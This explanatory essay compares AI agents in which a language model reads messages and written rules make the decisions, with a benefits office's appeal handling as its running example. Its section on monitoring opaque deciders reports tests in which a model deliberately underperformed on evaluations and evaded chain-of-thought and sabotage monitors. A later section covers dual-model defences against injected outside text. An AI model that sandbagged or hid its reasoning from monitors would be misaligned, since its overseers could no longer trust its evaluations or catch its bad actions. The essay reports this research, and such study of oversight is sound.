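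Rules can be hard to understand when their form doesn't suit the decision. Suppose a benefit depends on whether a claimant's rent exceeds her income. A single comparison would settle this, but a decision tree that can only compare each amount with a fixed number has to approximate it with many separate rules. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses an example with the same kind of boundary, where two quantities are equal, and finds the resulting rules no more informative to a human than the weights of a neural network. Designers can avoid this problem by letting the rules compare two values directly, one of the operations Wahde and Virgolin recommend.

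John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raises a deeper objection in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He considers a diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, both of which make the pavement wet. Words like "rain" and "sprinkler" make the diagram look easy to understand, but the model would behave exactly the same if random strings replaced them, and readers would no longer know what it was about. Wentworth argues that interpretability is precisely the problem of connecting a model's symbols to things in the world, and that logical models leave this problem as unsolved as neural networks do.

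The office's table does badly on his test. Replacing "appeal" with "X7" throughout the table and in the language model's output would not change any claimant's decision. But the lawyers who approved the table relied on the word "appeal" to understand it. Their understanding is correct only if the language model applies the word to the messages that they would call appeals, and no one can establish that by reading the table.

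This supports a weaker claim than the title of Wentworth's essay. A reviewer of the essay replied that the number of parts matters, since a model that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000. People would understand neither a model with a trillion parameters nor one with a quadrillion. The office's table is at the small end of this scale. Its labels are its weak point, but its other terms, such as dates and open claims, refer to entries that a clerk can look up.

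### The price of a readable decision

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Besides the three rules that match COMPAS, she cites her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included repair tickets and records of cables dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results led to larger gains because it helped the researchers find and correct errors in the data.

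She also makes the price of readability explicit. Her method looks for the set of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that people would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. "Tolerable cost" thus becomes a number that somebody has to choose and defend.

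Simple models can suffer less from data-entry errors in daily use, an advantage that doesn't appear in tests. People enter many of the factors behind a COMPAS score by hand. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with only the three facts that the short rule list needs.

Rudin limits her claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and numbers of offences. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains for images, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Later reviews are less optimistic. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) finds that traditional interpretable models are typically less accurate when relationships are highly nonlinear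 or involve many variables. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says the main limitation of rule-based methods is handling complex data such as images. The gap can be large. In an experiment on picking out certain consonants in recorded speech, a neural network scored about 0.95 and a small decision tree about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The evidence for readable decisions comes mostly from simple tables of facts. That suits the benefits office, whose table doesn't predict anything. A deadline of 30 days is correct because the legislation sets it, and a neural network trained on past cases could at best reproduce it. When a written rule determines the right decision, making the decision readable barely reduces accuracy. But the decision step of an agent that writes software would have to choose the next change to the code, and nobody knows how to put that choice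 into a table.

### Competition from agents without the restriction

An agent with a good, readable decision step may still lose customers to agents without one. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will abandon "tool" AIs, which give information and leave all actions to humans, for AIs that act, partly because these are faster. If a human overseer takes up half the time of each financial trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading. A firm therefore gains more from removing the overseer as its software improves.

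This argument has little force against the office's assistant, because the rule table acts at once and no human approves its decisions. Gwern's other argument applies more directly. An AI that can act can also choose not to, so it can match a tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. An opaque decider could likewise copy the office's table and depart from it only where that gave a better result. Gwern notes that the AI needs enough data to learn when not to act. Without that data, the extra freedom may make it worse.

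In a benefits office, the freedom to depart from the table is worth little, because doing so would usually break the law. Most commercial decisions have no such constraint. Gwern remarks that a linear model, one of the simplest kinds of statistical model, may be very safe, but that it would be hopeless to expect everybody to use one instead of a neural network. It is probably just as hopeless to expect everybody to use readable deciders in any business where a more flexible competitor makes more money.

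Events in 2026 support him, at least on what companies choose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. In such agents, the language model decides what to do next. OpenAI also reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Both examples show opaque models making long chains of decisions in a field where no one has a readable substitute, though neither comes from a comparison with a restricted agent on the same work.

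Defenders of restricted designs partly concede the point. Conjecture calls its approach slower and notes that AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, was far stronger than Deep Blue, which took engineers a great deal of handwork. Drexler accepts that single opaque agents may be efficient for driving or board games. For larger undertakings, such as building a factory, he expects the drawbacks of merging planning, decision-making and auditing into one opaque process to outweigh the benefits. If he's right, competition would favour some separation of roles, but not necessarily a decision step that people can work out by hand.

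### Judgement in reading

The premise that a readable program can't interpret messages also needs some qualification. The office could avoid free language by using a web form with eight tick boxes, but the claimant who wanted someone to "look at this again" would then have to know that the office calls this an appeal. She might tick "general question", making the same mistake the language model could have made. Some readable programs can handle free language, such as AT&T's phrase-spotting, and with only eight labels the loss in accuracy might be modest. The office could measure that loss on its own messages, as Rudin's weaker mandate would require.

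A greater difficulty is that reading can involve deciding. Suppose a claimant writes, "My rent went up in January and your letter of 3 March still uses the old figure." She may be reporting a change of circumstances, contesting the decision, or both. An official classifying the message would consider what she probably wants, what the law accepts as an appeal and which mistake would hurt her more. People wanted a readable procedure to handle these considerations. If the language model settles them when it picks a label, the table only carries out the result.

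Designers can move some of this judgement out of the model and into an explicit rule. The model could answer narrower questions, such as whether the message mentions a decision and whether the writer disagrees with any part of it. A rule could then treat every message with two yeses as an appeal, and lawyers could argue about that rule before the office adopted it. The model would still have to make some judgements. A claimant who writes "I suppose I'll have to live with your decision" may be accepting it or complaining about it, and a rule that uses only the model's answers can't determine which.

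The premise therefore holds best for requests that an ordinary reader would classify without hesitation. When a message is hard to classify, the opaque model that reads it comes closest to making the decision itself, and offices that deal with people in difficulty probably receive many such messages.

### The rival view: studying and monitoring opaque deciders

Many researchers would rather let opaque models make decisions and find better ways to understand or supervise them. Some study neural networks to work out which parts carry out which steps of a calculation. If they succeeded completely, the network would no longer be opaque and the first premise would no longer apply to it. This work has progressed slowly compared with the growth of the models. Chris Olah and his colleagues spent several years on a single image-recognition network, and specialists still disagree about whether such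 work can keep pace with larger ones.

Another way to oversee an opaque model is to read its chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many language models write before they answer or act. A person or another model can check these steps for signs of trouble. According to Gizmodo, Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this method valuable but "fragile". A reliable version would remove much of the reason for confining opaque models, since a monitor could stop a bad decision in any field, even where nobody can write rules.

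OpenAI's September report was a setback for chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being noticed and sometimes escaped detection in sabotage tasks. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

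These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't establish that Astra conceals its reasons in ordinary work. The company found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks. If the flags are reliable, this suggests that Astra misbehaves less. But if they depended on the written reasoning, some of the difference could come from Astra writing down less that would incriminate it.

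Fortune (2026) reported a further worry about looped Transformers, a design used in Astra that runs the same layers of a network repeatedly. Several safety experts feared that Astra would set a precedent and that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps. They were less worried about monitoring Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

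OpenAI regards monitoring as an additional layer of protection and relies primarily on training the model to behave well. This is a reasonable policy for work that no rule table can do, but it doesn't guarantee in advance how the model will behave. A monitor can catch a bad decision as it happens, but the office's lawyers want to rule some decisions out before anyone writes in. The office could combine the two approaches by monitoring its intent identifier, since comparing a short message with a single label is much easier than following an agent through hours of work.

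### The interface

The premise about the interface connects the others. Lawyers who check the table establish that a decision is lawful if the label and slots are true of the message. To promise that the whole assistant's decisions are lawful, somebody must also show that the label and slots are true. But these come from a model that, according to the argument's first premise, nobody can vouch for by inspecting it.

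Some guarantees hold even when the model misreads an appeal. Whatever label and date the model returns, the table never registers an appeal against a decision that is missing from the case record or more than 30 days old. But claimants care much more that the table registers every timely appeal, and it is guaranteed to do so only if the model returns the right label and date. A label may also carry information that its name doesn't state, in which case the lawyers have checked something other than what the table receives.

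The case for confining opaque models depends on this fourth premise, that the interface preserves enough. Whether it does depends on which errors the model makes and what information the labels contain, and no one can determine either by reading the table.

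## Agents in which a language model reads and rules decide

These agents differ in what the language model can pass to the rules. In some, the model can only issue a few fixed commands, while in others it describes a whole planning problem. Letting the model pass on more allows the agent to do more, but it also means the rules depend on more unverified output from the model.

### Commands from a fixed list

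Rasa, the chatbot company, now offers a system called CALM, which uses seven commands in place of a long list of intents. As Bocklisch and colleagues describe it, the language model can start a task, cancel it, fill a slot, make small talk, answer from a knowledge base, hand over to a human or ask the user to clarify. For every task the developer writes a "flow", a list of steps such as asking for an amount or calling the bank's payment software. The model sees the conversation so far and the available flows, and usually turns each new message into one to three commands. If a customer writes "I want to transfer $55 to John", it returns:

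```
StartFlow(transfer_money)
SetSlot(recipient, John)
SetSlot(amount, 55)
```

An ordinary program then runs the flow. It already has a recipient and an amount, so it checks that the account holds enough money, asks the customer to confirm and makes the transfer. If there isn't enough money, it deletes the amount and asks for another. No command can rewrite a flow, so the language model can't skip the balance check.

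CALM's commands can depend on earlier turns in the conversation, which intent labels usually ignored. If a customer answers "sadly" to the question "Are you traveling in economy class?", the model fills the slot with "true". A customer who corrects an amount and asks for her balance in the same message triggers two commands, one for each. The single word "card" leads to a request for clarification, because the bank has several flows for cards.

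The confirmation step shows the customer the amount and the recipient before any money moves, but her reply also goes through the language model, which fills a confirmation slot with true or false. If the model misreads a hesitant answer as a yes, the flow makes the transfer, so this check alone doesn't make the model's role peripheral. Having the customer press a "yes" or "no" button instead would take the model out of this step.

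Bocklisch and colleagues built the same banking assistant twice, once with CALM and GPT-4 and once with Rasa's older intent-based software, and tested both on 71 conversations. CALM passed 68 (95.8%) and the older software passed 34 (47.9%). The older software passed 22 of the 24 conversations in the largest group of tests, but only 12 of the other 47, of which CALM passed 44. It had particular trouble with ambiguous messages.

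Rasa sells CALM, and its developers used the tests as a guide when building both assistants. The tests varied what customers did but not how they worded it, although varied wording is a main reason for using a language model. Bocklisch and colleagues warn against relying too much on the figures. The comparison shows how much more the rules can do when they receive commands instead of intents. It cannot measure what is lost by relying on written rules, because rules decide in both assistants. The experiment dates from 2024, but Rasa's current documentation describes the same division of work and adds that specially trained models with only eight billion parameters can now issue the commands.

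Anyone can read CALM's flows and the commands the model issued, so when a transfer goes wrong, an engineer can see whether the model misread the customer or the flow contained a mistake, though not why the model chose those commands. However, the assistant can carry out only tasks for which somebody has written a flow. Developers can also let a language model reword the fixed replies, but Bocklisch and colleagues caution that the new wording may not keep the exact meaning, which would matter in a letter about an appeal.

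### Flow charts turned into code

Writing flows takes programming skills that a benefits lawyer may not have. *CoDial* (Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to convert an expert's flow chart into Colang, the programming language of Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. People can read and correct the code before anyone uses it. While the assistant runs, a second model rereads the whole conversation after every message and fills in the slots. A series of if-statements then uses the slots to select the next action.

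The researchers tested CoDial on STAR, a collection of conversations in which human operators followed flow charts for 24 kinds of task. With GPT-4o writing the code and GPT-4o mini filling the slots, the program picked the same action as the operator 60.1% of the time. When the researchers removed the if-statements and let GPT-4o mini choose the action itself, with a simplified flow chart in its instructions, agreement fell to 47.0%. Written rules improved performance in this test, but GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and a stronger one might follow the chart more faithfully.

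The rules also needed a structure designed by people. When GPT-4o organised the code without a set structure, agreement was only 36.1%. An older system whose designers wrote the program by hand reached 68.0%, though under easier conditions.

On a second benchmark, MultiWOZ, the human operators had followed no flow charts, so the researchers drew their own from example conversations. With GPT-4o mini filling the slots, CoDial gave users what they had asked for in 54.6% of conversations. When the researchers supplied the correct slots from the benchmark's annotations, it succeeded in 75.3%, so misreadings accounted for about 21 percentage points of the failure rate. GPT-5 mini, a better reader, raised the success rate to 70.8%, close to the 72.5% of an earlier system in which a language model also chose the actions.

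NeMo Guardrails is a mixed case. People can read a Colang program, but a line in it may be an instruction in plain English that a language model carries out. Developers can also let the model continue by itself when no flow fits the user's message. Similarly, the model in CoDial chooses from all available actions if the if-statements produce none. It chose 25% of all actions this way, and agreed with the operators on only 52.1% of them. About 70% of these choices were routine, such as saying goodbye or explaining that a request was out of scope.

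When a message matches nothing in the chart, the model can choose any action the assistant has, no matter how carefully the expert drew it. A benefits office could prevent this by sending every unmatched message to a clerk, though this would give the clerks more work.

Direct evidence of CoDial's readability is limited. Three people with no experience of it compared it with an older neural system on 50 conversation turns. They rated its decisions 4.27 out of 5 for ease of understanding, against 2.46 for the neural system. After seeing two examples of the generated code, they were only moderately confident that they could understand it. The flow chart might therefore be a better document for a benefits lawyer to approve than the code, provided somebody checks that the two agree.

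### A formal goal for a planner

A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to prepare problems for a planner. A human expert first writes a file that lists the actions a robot can take, what must be true before each one and what changes afterwards. GPT-4 reads a problem in English and writes a second file with the objects, the starting situation and the goal. The planner solves the problem, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English.

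In one problem, five blocks stand in a tower, in the order b1, b2, b4, b3, b5 from the bottom up. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b4 on b1 and b3 on b5, and no block may have more than one other block directly on top of it. When GPT-4 planned by itself, it put b3 on b5 and then tried to put b2 on b5 as well. When it instead wrote a formal version of the problem for the planner, the planner found a valid plan. The robot sets b5 on the table, puts b3 on b5, sets b4 and b2 on the table, and then stacks b1 on b2 and b4 on b1.

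GPT-4's first translation left out the fact that b1 was on the table and used a made-up term. It wrote a usable file only when given a worked example of the same kind of problem. Without such an example, LLM+P solved none of the 140 test problems. With one, it found valid plans for 90% of the block problems and all of the bartending problems, while GPT-4 alone solved 30% of the block problems and none of the bartending ones. Both approaches failed on every problem that involved painting patterns on floor tiles.

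Most failures came from faults in GPT-4's file, such as missing connections between floor tiles. These faults were easy to notice because they made the problems unsolvable. An error that leaves the problem solvable is more dangerous. If GPT-4 had left out the condition that b3 should be on b5, the planner would still have returned a valid plan, but for the wrong goal.

A person could catch that mistake by reading the three conditions of the goal, which is much easier than checking a long plan. An agent could also take the starting situation from sensors or records, as the benefits office takes dates from its case record, so that only the goal would depend on the model. Even then, the robot could do only what the expert's file lists, and somebody would have to write a new file for each new field.

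In 2023 language models planned poorly, which was a good practical reason for this arrangement. That reason is now much weaker. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several models on 360 newly generated tasks from eight fields. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three classical planners solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 after all meaningful names were replaced with random strings.

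Classical planners keep some advantages over language models. They run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, whereas the language models need clusters of specialised chips. They also did much better in some domains. In the rover domain, the best classical planner solved 34 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. Any plan a classical planner returns is also guaranteed to be valid, unlike a language model's.

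Corrêa and colleagues dealt with this lack of a guarantee by checking each plan with a separate program and discarding the invalid ones. Their procedure suggests a different design, in which an opaque model proposes a plan and a readable checker accepts or rejects it. The agent would then act only on plans that reach the goal according to the formal description. But a problem may have many valid plans, and the model would choose among them. If it chose a robot's quickest route to the recycling bin, and that route crossed a newly planted flower bed, the checker would accept the plan unless somebody had written a rule against it.

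Rules can also do part of the reading. In *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation*, Lian and Forbus (2025) use a program with handwritten grammar rules and a dictionary to interpret sentences. A language model rephrases each sentence into a simpler pattern and helps fill gaps in the dictionary. On short statements about science, the combination worked significantly better than the rule-based program alone and came closer to the results of a language model alone.

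People can follow every grammar rule that this program applies, but the language model's rephrasing remains opaque and can change the meaning before the rules apply. In the original sentence of one example, particles in a cooled gas move more slowly because they have less energy. The model's version puts the speed and the energy into separate sentences and drops the "because", so it loses the causal link that the system is meant to extract.

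### Probabilities instead of translations

A translation commits the agent to one reading of a sentence. In *CLIPS*, an assistant for puzzles and household tasks, the language model supplies only a probability, namely how likely a person is to use certain words if she wants to convey a certain command. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, combine this number with evidence from what the person has done so far. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. In simplified form it is

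P(goal | action, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(action | goal) × P(words | goal)

where the sign ∝ means that one calculates the right-hand side for every goal and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a player wants either a yellow gem or a blue one, and the assistant considers both equally likely. The player takes a step to the right. CLIPS assumes that people tend to prefer cheaper routes, and gives a route with cost Q the weight exp(−βQ), where a higher β means that people choose the cheapest route more reliably. If the yellow gem is five moves away for a player who starts to the right and seven for one who starts to the left, and β is 1, then

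P(right | yellow) = e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) = 0.88

If the distances to the blue gem are the other way round, P(right | blue) is 0.12.

The player then asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" She needs only a red key for the yellow gem. For the blue gem she needs a red key and a blue key, and might ask for either one first with equal probability. The language model estimates how likely her sentence is for each command, say 0.03 if she wants a red key and 0.001 if she wants a blue one. This gives

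P(words | yellow) = 0.03

P(words | blue) = 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0155

The products are 0.5 × 0.88 × 0.03 = 0.0132 for yellow and 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.0155 = 0.00093 for blue. The probability that she wants the yellow gem is therefore 0.0132 / (0.0132 + 0.00093), or about 93%, compared with 66% based on her words alone.

Anyone can redo this calculation and see how much depends on the language model. The step to the right favours the yellow gem by about seven to one. To reverse the conclusion, the model would have to rate her words more than seven times as likely if she wanted the blue gem as if she wanted the yellow one. The formula allows this, because it sets no lower limit on the probabilities the model may return. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose older models without chat training partly because their probabilities are more spread out.

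CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all possible goals. In one puzzle, the player asks the assistant to open a red door, and there are two. The assistant opens the one that leads to both of the gems she might want, since the other leads to only one of them.

The benefits office could apply the same principle to the claimant who wrote that her rent had gone up and that the office's letter still used the old figure. Suppose the office rates the harm of registering an appeal she didn't want at 2, and the harm of missing one she did want at 10. If p is the probability that she wants to appeal, the average harm is 2 × (1 − p) if the office registers an appeal and 10 × p if it doesn't, so it should register one whenever p is above one in six. Lawyers could debate the 2 and the 10 before the office adopted the rule, but they couldn't check p in a similar way.

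On 30 puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the actions. Human participants averaged 0.67. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, averaged 0.29, but it was given only the final picture of each puzzle, while the humans saw an animation. GPT-4V is also several generations old, so these results don't show whether CLIPS would beat a current language model working alone.

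The method evaluates every goal on a written list, which was feasible with four gems or up to 12 household tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect this exhaustive approach to break down when there are too many goals, plans and commands. It can't recognise a goal that isn't on the list, and this version has no step for asking the person what she meant.

### Opaque answers inside written logic

Some policies require judgement at several points. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) splits such a policy into narrow questions. Small language models answer each question from a fixed set of answers, and ordinary Python code combines the answers into a verdict. The code can also count words or pick out a passage without using a model. Mazza and Levi, who work for the company Plurai, use the method to check conversations and the work of other AI agents.

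In one task, a program has to decide whether an automated critic in a fitness app has judged a short coaching message correctly. The program counts the message's words and sentences in code and asks a small model five questions about points that need judgement, such as the message's content. The code then collects the violations and compares them with the critic's verdict. Two further questions test the critic's reasons. If the final verdict is wrong, an engineer can look through the recorded answers and find the one that caused the error.

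Claude Opus 4.8, a powerful model, can write these programs in place of a person. It drafts the questions and the code, tries them on examples, and revises whatever went wrong. It also invents cases in which the program might depart from the written policy. In tests with one small model, adding such cases improved accuracy on three of the four tasks. But Opus 4.8 also labels these cases, so the program's correctness depends partly on how Opus interprets the policy, and Mazza and Levi offer no formal proof that the program matches the policy.

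Besides coaching, the other tasks were to judge whether a support agent had called in a human at the right moment, check whether a research agent's plan followed three rules, and identify which tiles on a financial dashboard a user meant. A perfect score is 1, and the dashboard task gives partial credit.

| Model and method | Coaching | Calling in a human | Research plan | Dashboard tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
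| GPT-5.4 nano, whole policy at once | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SCOPE program | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, program made for GPT-5.4 nano | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, whole policy at once | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole policy at once | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Splitting up the policy helped the small model a great deal. The programs did about as well as much stronger models on three tasks but worse on coaching, where GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek by 16 points. Another inexpensive model reached 0.90 on coaching. The test sets were small, with 71 cases for coaching and 81 for research plans, so differences of two or three points mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 9 to 47 times as much to run as an inexpensive model with a SCOPE program.

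The programs also gave more consistent answers, which matters to an office that wants to treat identical messages alike. When the researchers ran the dashboard test five times, two inexpensive models with SCOPE programs changed their answers at least once in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37% for GPT-5.5. Part of this difference may be because the inexpensive models answered without reasoning first, while the two stronger models reasoned at length.

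Readable code doesn't guarantee readable judgement. The search for a program rewards accuracy, so it splits a policy only as far as the small model needs. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, a more capable model, the search on the coaching task ended with a single question that covered the whole policy. Accuracy rose from 0.87 to 0.93, but the program was now a line of code around an opaque model that made the whole decision. A designer who wants a readable decision has to require the split and accept any loss in accuracy.

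Small error rates on narrow questions can also add up. If a verdict depends on seven answers and each is correct 98% of the time, independently of the others, all seven are correct only 87% of the time. Some wrong answers won't change the verdict, but narrow questions don't necessarily make the whole decision safe. SCOPE avoids a separate risk by using its small models without further training. When designers train a network together with the rules that use its answers, the network can learn to use a label for something other than what its name suggests.

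The benefits office's two-question rule for recognising appeals would fit this form. The office would lose some flexibility, since a message that deserves different treatment for a reason the two questions don't cover would still get the standard treatment.

### Separate models for reading and choosing

An agent that reads emails or web pages takes in text from people it doesn't work for, and that text can influence what a language model does next. One way to protect the agent is to use two language models. A planner sees the user's request but never the outside text, and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the outside text but can't choose any action. *LACUNA* (2026) traces this "dual-LLM" design to Willison (2023) and to CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

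*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) illustrates the idea with a request to summarise three emails and send the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. The planner writes instructions to fetch the emails and store them under a name, without seeing their contents. The next instruction has the quarantined model summarise the stored text, and the last sends the result to the user. The emails influence the wording of the message but not the decision to send it. The quarantined model could still write a misleading summary, and the user might act on it.

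People can read the planner's instructions, and in this example they could do so before any outside text has reached a model. But the planner is also a language model, so they can't follow how it arrived at those instructions. CaMeL's rules limit how outside text can affect the choice, but an opaque model still makes the choice, so CaMeL doesn't fit the pattern in which people write the decision procedure.

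The separation also needs enforcement. *LACUNA* points out that using different models for different calls is by itself only a convention, and that a call sent to the wrong model can still leak information. It therefore has the programming language reject code that would show the planner protected data.

The separation reduces performance somewhat. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as "comparatively modest" on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, and reports that CaMeL was considerably more secure than three simpler defences. The loss is likely to depend on the task. Summarising emails takes the same steps whatever the emails contain, but when a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, nobody can write the plan without reading the email.

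*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) examines this difficulty in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to write the whole plan before seeing the screen, so the plan must cover every likely possibility. If a task has five points at which any of three screens might appear, there are 3⁵, or 243, possible paths. Performance was lower and costs were higher on tasks with an unclear starting situation. The design was still workable, and better instructions for the planner, including explicit steps for checking the screen, reduced the loss considerably.

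The benefits office has to act on the claimant's message, which is outside text, so its choice of action can't be independent of outside text. It could have the quarantined model return one of the eight labels, with a separate branch for each. If people write the branches, this is the assistant the office already has.

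## How misread intent biases decisions

The lawyers who checked the benefits office's rule table approved g(t, c), where t is the label that correctly describes what the claimant wants and c is her case record. But the office doesn't have t. It has f(m), the language model's reading of her message m, so it carries out g(f(m), c). The decision step is correct only relative to its input, and by setting the label, the language model selects which of the decisions possible for her case record the office makes.

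Anyone who reads the table can confirm that a decision follows from the label and the record. The reasoning is therefore valid in the logician's sense, but it is sound only if its premises, including the label, are also true.

Suppose again that the model labels the claimant's message of 20 March a general question. In May her adviser asks why the office never registered an appeal. A clerk finds the label, the matching row of the table and a copy of the information page, and can show that every step followed the published rules. This doesn't resolve the complaint, because the model had mislabeled the message before the first rule was applied.

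A misreading leads to a wrong decision only if g(f(m), c) differs from g(t, c), so confusing two labels that have the same consequence does no harm. CoDial's much higher success rate with correct slots showed that many misreadings do matter. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, ran a similar test in which ChatGPT listed what the user wanted, a program searched a database for it, and ChatGPT then wrote a reply. Users reached their goal in 31% of conversations when ChatGPT relied on its own list and in 47% when it received the correct one. With a few worked examples in its instructions, the figures were 44% and 68%. ChatGPT also wrote the replies, so this didn't test written rules, and the 2023 model is long out of date.

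In the same study, people talked to ChatGPT directly and judged 76% of 25 conversations successful, after making about one clarification or correction per conversation. The automatic scoring was stricter, so the percentages aren't comparable. But these people could correct a misreading when they saw it, while the benefits office's claimants can't because they never see their label.

### Random errors

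Suppose the model misses 3% of appeals, regardless of who writes them or how. These errors favour no group, but they bias outcomes in one direction, because the table's date check will stop many appeals that nobody meant to make, while no rule can restore an appeal that the model missed.

If a claimant sends ten messages during a long claim, and the model has an independent 3% chance of misreading each one, it has a 26% chance of misreading at least one.

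### Errors that fall unevenly

Suppose claimants send 1,000 appeals in a year. Group A writes in the style of most of the model's training text, and group B writes in a dialect or a second language.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals sent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Recognised as appeals | 776 (97%) | 176 (88%) | 952 (95.2%) |
| Lost | 24 (3%) | 24 (12%) | 48 (4.8%) |

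Each group loses 24 appeals, but group B sends only a fifth of all appeals, so its members are four times as likely to lose theirs. A simple count of losses would not show this difference, and the overall rate of 95.2% would satisfy a contract that required 95%.

The rule table treats everyone alike throughout. In symbols,

P(decision | label, case record, group) = P(decision | label, case record)

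which means that once the label and the record are fixed, knowing the group adds nothing. An auditor who compares the table's decisions with its inputs will confirm this equation no matter how badly the model reads. The groups differ in another quantity, P(label is "appeal" | claimant wants to appeal, group), which is 0.97 for group A and 0.88 for group B. To estimate it, the auditor has to go back to the original messages.

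Better overall accuracy can even widen the relative gap. If the supplier's next version recognises 99% of group A's appeals and still 88% of group B's, overall recognition rises to 96.8%. Group A now loses eight appeals, and group B's loss rate is 12 times group A's. Group B is no worse off, but an office that watches only the overall figure will see an improvement and have no reason to investigate.

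### Evidence from speech recognition

If the office also accepts telephone calls, a speech recognition model has to transcribe them before the intent identifier can read them. Researchers have measured how such models' errors differ between groups for years, usually by word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words the transcript substitutes, deletes and inserts, and N is the number of words spoken.

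Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in five American locations. They matched 2,141 short recordings from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the recording. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system, the most accurate, had rates of 27% and 15%. For an office that acts on individual calls, the share of useless transcripts is more informative than these averages. If a transcript is useless when more than half of its words are wrong, 23% of the Black speakers' recordings fell into that category, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

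The two groups' recordings came from separate interview collections, so differences in place and recording conditions could explain part of the gap. Koenecke and colleagues therefore also compared short phrases with identical wording spoken by Black and white speakers, and found an equally large gap. They concluded that the systems had trouble with pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. Error rates also rose with the number of African American English features in a recording. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) describes one such feature, dropping a final consonant so that "cold" sounds like "coal". It also cites research that found more errors around the habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly. Such errors are systematic, so a caller can't avoid them by calling again.

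Later studies still find gaps. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) examined conversations between nurses and patients at home. It found that an Amazon speech recognition system had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison. The researchers tested nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Every model had its highest error rate for Black speakers, and the gap between Black and white speakers was statistically significant for eight of the nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had error rates of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers.

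Read speech is easier to transcribe than spontaneous speech, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2020. Still, the absolute gap is much smaller here, at under six percentage points compared with 16, while the ratio is larger, at 3.0 compared with 1.8. Which matters more depends on the consequences of an error. Someone who dictates text messages benefits from the lower error rate and has little reason to consider the ratio. For the benefits office, the ratio matters because it shows which claimants bear the remaining errors.

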